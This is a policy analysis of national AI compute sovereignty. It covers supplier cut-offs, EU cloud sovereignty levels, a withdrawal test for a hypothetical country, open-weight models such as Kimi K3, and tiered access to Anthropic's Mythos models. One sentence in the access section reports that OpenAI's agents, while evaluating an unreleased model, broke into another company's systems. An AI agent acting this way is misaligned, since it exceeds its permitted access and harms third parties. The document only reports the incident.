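Even an accurate count of licensed chips can overstate what the host country gains. Up to two-thirds of Qatar's 300,000 chips will go to data centers that American companies own. If Qatari companies get the remaining 100,000, the national total is three times the number they own. The UAE's exemption covers Amazon and xAI as well as G42, so a rise in Emirati imports could mostly reflect American operators' growth.

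Export status is most useful for countries that need licenses, because the approved volume limits their legal imports in the near future. For countries that need none, customs records and the power supply of data centers are better evidence. Malaysia is now a test of how much the status itself matters. If Malaysian companies' server imports fall sharply in 2027 while exempt American companies' imports keep growing, the license requirement is probably the reason. If both fall, the cause is more likely something that affects every buyer, such as a shortage of chips or electricity.

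## Testing whether a foreign supplier could cut a country off

An export ban stops new chips from arriving but leaves the installed ones running. A foreign company that operates a data center can also shut down its installed chips remotely. To measure this risk, an analyst has to find out what each site needs from foreign suppliers and how long it could run without them.

### How a supplier stops a service

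Suppose a US company runs a cloud region in Marenia. Each time a customer logs in or starts a machine, the control plane checks that the customer's account is active. An administrator in the United States can suspend the account. The next check then fails, and the customer can no longer use the chips, even though they are undamaged.

The supplier can also revoke encryption keys. Cloud providers encrypt stored data, and a server needs a key to read it. If the provider holds the key and withdraws it, the data become unreadable the next time a program asks for the key. Programs that already have the data in memory may continue until someone restarts them.

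Revoking software licenses cuts a country off more slowly. Some licensed programs check in with the supplier at intervals and run until a check fails, while others run until their license expires.

If a supplier withholds updates and support, nothing stops working at first. Over time, attackers find flaws that the operator cannot repair, and the operator has to accept the risk or disconnect the affected machines. Refusing to supply spare parts takes effect even more slowly. If 10% of servers fail each year and the operator has no replacements, about 99% still work after a month and 90% after a year.

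| Route | What the customer loses | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts | Logins and running services | Minutes to a day |
| Revoking keys | Access to encrypted data | At once, or at the next restart |
| Ending licenses | The licensed software | Days to a year or more, depending on the contract |
| Withholding updates and support | Security fixes and expert repairs | Weeks to months |
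| Refusing spare parts | Machines that break down | Months to years |

The recent cases below all involve lost accounts or services, so the other times in the table are estimates based on how the systems work.

### Recent cases

On February 6, 2025, President Trump issued an order that led to sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. According to JusticeInfo, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but said it had never suspended services to the court itself.

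That statement did not say who had disconnected Khan. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the ICC, not Microsoft, had made the decision, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct this testimony and apologized for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' summary of The Register's reporting, *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. A dataset should therefore record that an official lost service after US sanctions, and mark who cut it off as disputed.

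Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with large Russian shareholders, lost its Microsoft services in July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned it on July 18. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that employees could not reach their email or company data, and that the company turned to the Indian firm Rediff for communication. Nayara argued in a Delhi court that EU sanctions were not binding in India or the United States, according to Dhanam's *Delhi HC notice to Microsoft over suspension of services*. S&P Global quotes the company's complaint about "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

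Microsoft restored full access at 10 a.m. on July 30, before the court took up the matter again (Rediff, 2025). Nayara credited the court, but Microsoft said only that it was talking to the EU about keeping the service running, so the reason for the reversal is uncertain.

Microsoft also disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry on September 25, 2025, in this case by its own decision. It kept providing cybersecurity to Israel. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that an internal review had found evidence supporting parts of a Guardian investigation.

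The Guardian's article gave the Israeli unit 50 days' warning. According to the Guardian extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved the phone calls it had intercepted out of a Dutch data center within days of publication. Sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

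The widest cut-off began on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, access to its AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* explains that Anthropic could not identify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Anthropic said the government had cited national security without giving details, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

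The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The interruption had lasted 19 days. Having their own data centers did not protect foreign customers, because they did not have the models' weights.

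### What sovereign clouds protect against

Cloud providers sell several designs meant to reduce these risks. The lightest adds software controls to a provider's ordinary cloud. Stanford HAI's July 2026 review of commercial offerings describes a Microsoft service that lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud. This can prevent Microsoft from reading the stored data, but Microsoft can still close the account. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. Stanford HAI takes such promises as an implicit admission that US orders can still reach these clouds.

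A stronger design puts the service in a European subsidiary. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is physically separate from its other data centers, and only EU residents operate it. That makes it harder for an administrator in Seattle to suspend an account. But Amazon owns the German subsidiaries that run the cloud, so the US government can still pressure the parent company.

In a third design, a local company runs the cloud with licensed American software. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defense company Thales, uses Google's technology, and the French joint venture Bleu uses Microsoft's. S3NS and Bleu staff control the accounts, and the structure is meant to block data requests under the US CLOUD Act. The US government could still forbid Google or Microsoft from supplying updates.

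Disconnected installations run on the customer's premises or in another secure building, without a link to the provider's global network. Stanford HAI finds that defense and security agencies are the main users. A remote administrator cannot suspend an account on a disconnected system, but many still need updates. Milward told MPs that one Microsoft product, Azure Local, can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload." Stanford HAI also questions how isolated some systems sold as disconnected are.

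A fully domestic stack would use local operators, software and chips. Stanford HAI found none among the smaller companies it reviewed, since all of them depended on foreign chips, cloud partners or models. European providers such as OVHcloud and STACKIT, which develop their own cloud technology but buy foreign chips, come closest.

| Design | Remote suspension | Loss of updates | US legal demands | Loss of chips and parts |
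|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's European subsidiary | Harder, but possible | Exposed | Exposed through the parent | Exposed |
| Local company, licensed software | Mostly protected | Exposed | Data mostly protected, software exposed | Exposed |
| Disconnected installation | Protected while disconnected | Exposed | Depends on who manages it | Exposed |
| Domestic operator and software, foreign chips | Protected | Mostly protected | Mostly protected, except for chips | Exposed |
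| Fully domestic stack | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |

Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the review's four authors is a consultant to Google. There is little sign that the funding softened the review, because it concludes that these companies' products often deepen dependence on them.

### The EU's sovereignty levels

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) turns similar distinctions into a scale for buying cloud services, with five Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels (SEALs). Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* (June 2026) sets out what should happen at SEAL-2 and above if foreign support ends.

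| Level | Control by non-EU companies | If foreign support ends |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Exclusive, under foreign law | No guarantee |
| SEAL-1 | Exclusive, with EU law hard to enforce | No guarantee |
| SEAL-2 | Indirect | Service continues without updates or security patches |
| SEAL-3 | Marginal | Service continues, with a full guarantee |
| SEAL-4 | None | No critical foreign dependency |

Assessors rate a provider on eight objectives, such as legal exposure, operations and supply chain, and the provider's overall level is the lowest of the eight. The Commission also calculates a weighted score to rank the bidders that meet the minimum level. Supply chain counts for 20% of this score and environmental sustainability for 5%. A provider that got zero for supply chain and full marks for everything else would still score 80%, although it might be unable to replace a broken chip. The level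 is therefore more useful than the score for estimating the effect of a cut-off.

In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four contracts worth up to €180 million over six years and required at least SEAL-2. According to its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), STACKIT, Scaleway and a group that includes OVHcloud reached SEAL-3. The fourth winner, a group led by Proximus that uses S3NS, reached SEAL-2.

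The Commission described SEAL-3 services as "immune from supply chain disruption from non-EU third parties." That is too strong for AI, because these providers would eventually need new foreign chips. The Commission acknowledges in its guidance that SEAL-4 is not a practical target today because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. The assessment also relies on bidders' own declarations, which took the assessors considerable effort to evaluate.

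The EU may soon have a second scale. A law that the Commission proposed in June 2026 would set four assurance levels for cloud services to public bodies. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes the main requirements:

- Level 1: the provider keeps its infrastructure and customer data in the EU.
- Level 2: all staff are in the EU as well, and a foreign-controlled provider takes measures to keep the service running and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
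- Level 3: the provider is under EU ownership and control, or comes from an approved country whose government cannot compel providers to disrupt service.
- Level 4: the provider is under EU control without exceptions, and no foreign entity controls its software.

Mondaq reports the Commission's working assumption that about 70% of public-sector workloads would need only Level 1, about 20% Level 2, and about 1% Level 4, which leaves roughly 9% for Level 3. If that is right, most of these workloads could stay on clouds that a US company can switch off.

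The numbers on the two scales do not correspond, so a dataset should record which scale each rating comes from. The Proximus group, with S3NS, is rated SEAL-2, but Mondaq describes joint ventures like S3NS as the realistic way for American providers to reach Level 3 of the proposed law. The law is unlikely to pass before 2027, and its levels may change.

### A withdrawal test

Ratings describe single services, while a national estimate has to combine many sites of different sizes. An analyst can do this by estimating how much of a country's compute would still work one day, one month and one year after a supplier withdrew:

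Share still working = sum over all sites of (capacity × fraction still working) ÷ total capacity

1. Define the withdrawal. One company closing its accounts does much less damage than all American suppliers stopping everything at once.
2. List the running compute at each site, with its operator and the source of its software.
3. Find out who can suspend accounts, who holds the keys, when the licenses expire, and how many spare parts are on site. Contracts answer some of this. A drill in which the operator disconnects from the supplier for a day is better evidence.
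4. Estimate the fraction of each site that would still work on each date, and add up the results.

Marenia's running compute was between 60,000 and 170,000 H100-equivalents, so this scenario assumes 100,000. An American cloud provider runs 60,000 of these, a local company runs 25,000 with licensed American software, and a domestic cloud runs 15,000 with open-source software. All the chips are American. In the scenario, every US supplier withdraws accounts, keys, updates and parts on the same day, but existing software licenses remain valid.

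The local operators lose 10% of their machines a year to breakdowns. The company with licensed software also disconnects some machines that it can no longer patch, so only half of its compute is working after a year.

| Data center | Before | One day | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud provider | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local company, licensed US software | 25,000 | 25,000 | 24,750 | 12,500 |
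| Domestic cloud, open-source software | 15,000 | 15,000 | 14,850 | 13,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 40,000 | 39,600 | 26,000 |
| Share still working | | 40% | 40% | 26% |

How much compute Marenia keeps depends heavily on the license terms. If the local company's software needs a new license every two weeks, Marenia has 15% of its compute after a month and 13.5% after a year. If the license never expires and the company accepts the risk of running without patches, Marenia has 36% after a year.

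In a milder scenario, US suppliers refuse only new chips and spare parts. Marenia then keeps 99% of its compute after a month and 90% after a year. But the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year of Epoch AI's data, and if it kept growing at that rate, Marenia's share of the world total would fall by about two-thirds over the year.

The test counts working chips but not the models that run on them. A domestic cloud that mostly gives customers access to a closed American model over the internet could therefore pass the test even after losing its main service. Such models are best listed separately.

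The test can be run only very roughly for the EU. The Commission estimates that EU-based providers had about 15% of the European cloud market in 2022, according to Inside Global Tech. In the Oxford census, European companies ran at most 6 of the EU's 27 cloud regions with AI chips, or 22%. Based on these figures, if every foreign operator withdrew, perhaps a fifth of the AI compute for rent in the EU would still work the next day. Neither figure measures compute directly, and both leave out private clusters.

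### If the host government seizes the site

The zeros for the American provider hold only if Marenia leaves the provider's data center alone. The government could send police to seize the machines, whether or not an existing law allows it.

Seizure would not restore service on the first day. Local engineers would have to erase the provider's software, install something they could run themselves, and recover customers' data from backups outside the provider's control. Suppose that after a year they had half of the machines that had not broken down working again:

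60,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 27,000

Marenia would then have 53,000 H100-equivalents, or 53% of its original compute, instead of 26%. The provider also has a reason to resist an order to withdraw, because Marenia could seize billions of dollars of its equipment.

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), Yew, Creasey and colleagues compare today's AI deals with the agreements that gave American and British companies control of Middle Eastern oil in the 20th century. They note that oil companies came for a resource the host country already had, while AI companies bring the resource with them. This difference makes seizure a weaker remedy. A government that took over its oil fields could keep pumping, but Marenia could not replace the machines it seized. It would have nothing to seize if its ministries used cloud services from data centers in another country.

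### Whether a cut-off is likely

Milward gave MPs the main argument against worrying about a cutoff, which is that a company that chose to cut off its customers would soon have no business left. He also said that technology is one of America's largest exports, so the US government has its own reasons not to disrupt it. The cases partly support him. Microsoft restored Nayara's services within two weeks of the sanctions, and its cuts in Israel applied to one unit. None of the cases targeted a country's whole economy.

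But Milward's argument covers only cut-offs that a company chooses. He was answering MP Charlie Maynard, who had said that the US government has "a much bigger stick" to use on Microsoft than anybody else. The Anthropic case supports Maynard's view, because Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep selling its best models but disabled them as soon as the order arrived.

That order also harmed the United States, because American customers lost access too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users, which would do less harm to the United States and so make the order easier to issue.

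A government can also gain from the possibility of a cut-off without ordering one. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, noted that the White House currently prefers tariffs as a weapon and asked what would stop it from suspending cloud services. If British ministers think a trade dispute could interrupt hospital software, they may concede something before anyone makes a threat. Such concessions are hard to observe, so the lack of a nationwide cut-off is poor evidence that the leverage is small.

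The business argument is a good reason to think a sudden, nationwide cut-off is improbable in normal times, but it doesn't justify ignoring the dependence. Analysts should publish the withdrawal test's results without multiplying them by a guessed probability, because a country's bargaining position depends on what it would lose and how soon. In the scenario above, Marenia would lose 60% of its compute on the first day. If most of its compute lasted a month instead, its government would have time to negotiate, go to court or move its work elsewhere.

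## Allowing for models that anyone can download

A country with few chips and no AI company of its own can still download a strong open-weight model, which no supplier can then withdraw. Chip counts are more misleading when the downloadable models are better and need less hardware.

### What a downloader gets

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on July 27, 2026, along with a technical report and three of its training tools. The license lets anyone download, change and run the model, but large commercial services have to accept extra terms. The files total about 1.4 terabytes, which would take about three hours to download over a 1-gigabit connection. Moonshot can't recall them afterward, so a ministry with its own copy could ignore an order like the one that interrupted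 Anthropic's models for 19 days.

People who download a model do not get its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with a full account of the data, so a country can adjust these models but not rebuild them. Developers also decide what to leave out of training. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of K3's successor. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%.

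A model also needs software to run it, and that software keeps improving. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) reports that in October, Nvidia engineers published an update to vLLM, a free program for running models, that made K3 generate text 1.5 to 2 times as fast on the same chips. A country that could not get such updates would need up to twice as many chips for the same work. Setup mistakes can do even more harm. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which one model's accuracy on hard science questions ranged from roughly 0% to 85%, depending only on which company ran it.

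### Who publishes the strongest open models

Most of the leading developers of open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, are based in Beijing. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are based in Hangzhou. The strongest American open-weight model is Ergo, which Seattle-based Amazon released on December 1, 2026. Mistral AI in Paris is the best-known European developer.

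Use is at least as concentrated as development. Mozilla found that open-weight models made up eight of the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure how far an open model trails closed ones is to find when a closed model first reached its score on some test. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for December 3, 2026, using an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every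 day until a better open model comes out.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI averaged the gap on its own capabilities index over the first months of 2026. Mozilla used the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared scores on hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also compared hacking scores, which The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

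| What the tests cover | Gap | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 3 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of software tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
| Hacking | 4–7 months | July 2026 | AISI |

The gap also varies within general work. According to Mozilla, K3 ranked first for building websites and almost tied the best closed model at operating a computer through text commands (88.3 against 88.8). It did worse on professional tasks such as reports and analyses, where Claude Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points. On the standard Elo scale, that lead means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Open models fall further behind on very long documents. On a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini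 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a trend line through Artificial Analysis's main index that projected the gap would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not trust the projection, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. Raschka later found a gap of 93 days for that date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of tests, since each test suits models from a particular period. Once most models do well on a test, it can no longer show much of a gap.

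All these figures leave out models that laboratories keep private, so the real gap is probably larger.

### The hardware for one copy

K3.1 Pro is K3 with additional training, as Kimi's announcement explains, so the two need the same hardware. Stored in 16 bits each, K3's parameters would take up about 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot released them in a 4-bit format, half a byte each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

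The chips also need memory for users' text, which brings the total to more than 2 terabytes, according to 字母榜 (2026), in *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型*. AI servers usually hold eight chips:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for the weights alone | Servers for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 18 | 4 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 10 | 2 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 | 2 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 5 | 1 |

The smallest setup is therefore one server with eight B300s, which are enough to hold the model. 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) describes a test in which such a server handled ten simultaneous requests of 64,000 tokens each in 100 seconds. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which serve many users more efficiently. 快刀青衣's *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026) puts the price of 64 at about 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million.

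### From one server to a national service

NVIDIA (2026) tested K3 on coding and office tasks, with each user getting about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, 48 GB300 chips served 48 requests at once, or one per chip, while 32 chips from the newer Vera Rubin generation served 1,024, or 32 per chip.

Suppose a ministry has 10,000 officials, and a tenth of them have a request running at the busiest moment. Suppose also that a national service covers 50 million people, and 1% of them have a request running at its peak. At Nvidia's rates, they would need:

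| | Requests at once | GB300 chips | Power | Vera Rubin chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 32 | 0.1 MW |
| National service | 500,000 | 500,000 | 625 MW | 15,600 | 49 MW |

The GB300 figures are probably too high for a government that accepts slower answers, because each chip could then serve more people. Even so, half a million GB300s is about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, at least seven times what Marenia has. A mid-sized country can give K3 to a ministry with either generation of chips, but it would probably need the newest ones to give it to everyone, and most countries need American approval to get those.

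### Do chip counts still matter?

For work that needs only a few copies of a model, chip counts badly overstate inequality between countries, since almost any state can run a model close to the best. Eight GB200s would cost $300,000 at the $37,500 each that Google reportedly paid, which almost any government can afford. A country with one million H100-equivalents has a thousand times as many as a country with 1,000, but their foreign ministries could ask K3.1 Pro the same question and get equally good answers.

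Staffing may be a bigger obstacle to using open models than price. In a survey for Mozilla, the share of developers who got models into regular use was 12 percentage points lower for open models than for closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to poor tools rather than the models themselves. Only 17% of respondents said the models weren't good enough, while 27% named the cost of computing.

The opposing view is that chip counts are still a useful measure of access, because inference compute limits how much work a model can do. Moonshot's experience supports this. It had K3's weights before anyone else, but three days after launching the model on July 16, it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of compute.

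More compute can also make the same model more capable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that when GPT-5.3 Codex's token limit was raised from 2 million to 10 million, the hacking tasks it could manage went from those that take a person 3.1 hours to those that take 10.5 hours. If open models behave similarly, a country with five times the compute could get both more and better work from the same downloaded model. Inference capacity, counted by chip generation, therefore remains the better guide for administration and the economy.

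In contests such as cyber operations, being a few months behind can matter more than the number of copies of a model or the volume of work they do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of tasks, while K3.1 Pro, released 100 days later, solved 81%. A state one release behind would have had a much weaker tool for attacks, and running more copies of K3 might not have made up for it.

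AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities from open ones. But many defenders are slow to use that time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. An attacker doesn't need the best model to attack a hospital that installs updates late. The gap matters most when both sides move quickly, or when the target is a flaw that nobody has found yet.

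### An adjusted measure of access

A fairer estimate of a country's access reports three things next to its chip count:

- The best model it could run with no foreign permission. This can be a domestic model or an open-weight one whose license allows the use.
- How far that model trails the frontier, in general and on the task that matters for the question.
- How many copies domestic chips could run. For each chip generation, divide the number of chips by the number that one copy needs, and add up the results.

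Only chips that would survive a foreign withdrawal should count toward the copies. In the withdrawal test, Marenia had 100,000 H100-equivalents, but its domestic cloud with open-source software ran only 15,000 of them. If all of these are H200s, at 16 per copy:

15,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 940 copies

Marenia's entry would list Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 93-day gap, and 940 copies. Dividing all 100,000 by 16 would have given 6,250 copies. GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking, trails by 6 to 7 months, so a study of cyber operations should use that model and gap instead.

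The number of copies does not measure how fast each one runs, and K3 is slow on H200s. GLM-5.2, a smaller model, fits on a single server with eight H200s, so the same chips could run 1,875 copies of it.

### If the releases stop

The measure assumes that developers will keep publishing weights. If they stopped today, Marenia would keep its 940 copies, but in a year its model would trail by 458 days instead of 93.

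Moonshot has kept its promises so far, including one to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by November 4. But it needs compute to build its next model, and the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. China's draft export rules exempt open-source releases, though the government could change that. Officials in Washington debated banning open-weight models during the summer and decided against it. By July 28, 133 organizations had signed a letter against early restrictions, according to 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, though Anthropic was notably not among them.

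An analyst can test this dependence by removing the leading country's models and remeasuring the gap. Without the Chinese releases, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison is Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Losing China's developers would therefore set Marenia back about three months at first, and more if Amazon did not keep up.

Some governments are paying for national models as a substitute for foreign ones. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model built under South Korea's "Sovereign AI" program. It has about a quarter as many parameters as K3, so it needs far less memory. A national model like this may start further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro, but the country can keep improving it after foreign releases end.

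## Finding out who can use the strongest models

The strongest models are closed, so other countries can use them only as long as the developer and its government allow it. Evidence of who has that permission comes from release announcements, partner lists, government orders and contracts, not from chip counts.

### Counting frontier developers

A country with its own frontier developer depends least on foreign permission, although it may still need foreign chips. The number of frontier developers in a country depends on which developers the analyst counts as frontier.

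Epoch AI's list of large models sets a low threshold for training compute. Our World in Data's chart based on that list, *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, counts models that took more than 10²³ operations to train, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Grok 4 took about 5,000 times that many. Legal thresholds are higher. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives 10²⁵ operations for the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ for the previous US federal threshold.

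The chart counts models cumulatively since 2019 instead of counting companies, so one busy company can give its country a high total. A model whose authors work in two countries counts once for each country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its models can add to Britain's total even though its parent company is American.

Epoch also has to estimate training compute when a developer does not report it. The standard formula is:

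Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the old US threshold, while half as many tokens would put it well under, at 6 × 10²⁵. But leading companies now often disclose neither the parameter count nor the token count. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

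Epoch keeps a separate table for models that plausibly pass the threshold, and warns that it may have missed some whose developers disclose little. The list probably covers Moonshot's models better than Anthropic's, because Moonshot publishes its parameter counts. Such gaps affect a count of models more than a count of developers, because a developer as prominent as Anthropic is unlikely to be left out entirely.

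Lists that name developers also differ. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says "frontier developer" usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it also names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The United States therefore has three or six frontier developers and China has none or two, depending on whether the additional companies are counted. Adding xAI and Amazon, which the list omits, would bring the US total to eight.

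A cutoff based on benchmark scores and release dates doesn't require secret numbers, but it can change the count of frontier developers overnight. In Raschka's comparison, Moonshot's best model was 93 days behind the closed models on December 3, 2026. Under a rule of "no more than 90 days behind", Moonshot would have counted as a frontier developer on November 30 but not on December 1, even though its best model hadn't changed. Analysts should therefore publish the count at two or three cutoffs, such as 90, 180 and 365 days.

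### Levels of access to one model

Most countries have no frontier developer, so what matters is how much access foreign developers give them. A single model can have five groups of users:

| Users | What they can do | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Use the model before release, sometimes without safeguards | Safety reports, leaks, incident reports |
| Government testers | Examine it for dangerous abilities | Testing agreements, the developer's safety reports |
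| Selected partners | Use a restricted version for approved purposes | Partner announcements |
| Paying customers | Use the released version | Price lists and terms of service |
| The public in listed countries | Use it through an app, often with usage limits | Lists of supported countries |

Use by staff is the hardest to observe. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents were evaluating an unreleased model in early May 2026. OpenAI's researchers explained this publicly in August, after the agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

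Government testing is easier to trace. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI already did so. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

A government that tests a model cannot necessarily use it for its own work, so a dataset needs separate columns for testing and use. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, appears to do more than test. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Claude Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

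A model announced as publicly available may still be unavailable in some countries. For example, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as "available everywhere" when it launched, but the company does not offer its models in mainland China. An analyst should check the developer's country list on the date in question and save a copy, because the lists change.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

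Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much these groups can differ. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, would use it to find flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

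Partners could scan their own software and open-source programs, and test systems by simulating attacks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use across the whole project. After that, the price would be $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Partners also agreed to share what they learned where they could.

All eleven named partners were American. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* reported that no European institution had access in the first weeks, although the Bank of England had received a briefing. The briefing does not count as access because the bank's staff could not use the model to check their own systems.

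Foreign organizations joined in larger numbers in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It chose them after working for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry and the US government, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The announcement did not name the countries, so it doesn't show whether a given country, such as Poland, had access.

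| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Eleven partners and more than 40 other organizations have Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations |
| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5, and Glasswing partners can upgrade to Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Everyone loses Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US order |
| June 26 | Anthropic gets permission to restore Mythos 5 to selected US organizations |
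| July 1 | The public regains Fable 5 |
| September 1 | Approved partners get Mythos 5.1 |
| October 6 | Security teams can apply for three levels of access |

The June 12 order affected partners unequally. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some organizations kept Mythos Preview while the newer models were offline. According to Chatham House, the first organizations to regain Mythos 5 were all American. The EU had won an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it days later because of the order.

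The gap between the first partners and the public was 63 days, from April 7 to June 9. The public lost Fable 5 after only three days, so 85 days is a fairer figure. Even that is too low, because many partners had been using the model for several weeks before Anthropic announced the project.

The gap has not closed for hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5 detected a request about cybersecurity or most of biology and chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users had nearly everything that the partners had, but a hospital's security team did not.

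The newest versions divide users in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted organizations with the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. On a test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. A dataset should record access by type of task, because recording "yes" for access through Fable 5.2 would be accurate for office work but not for hacking.

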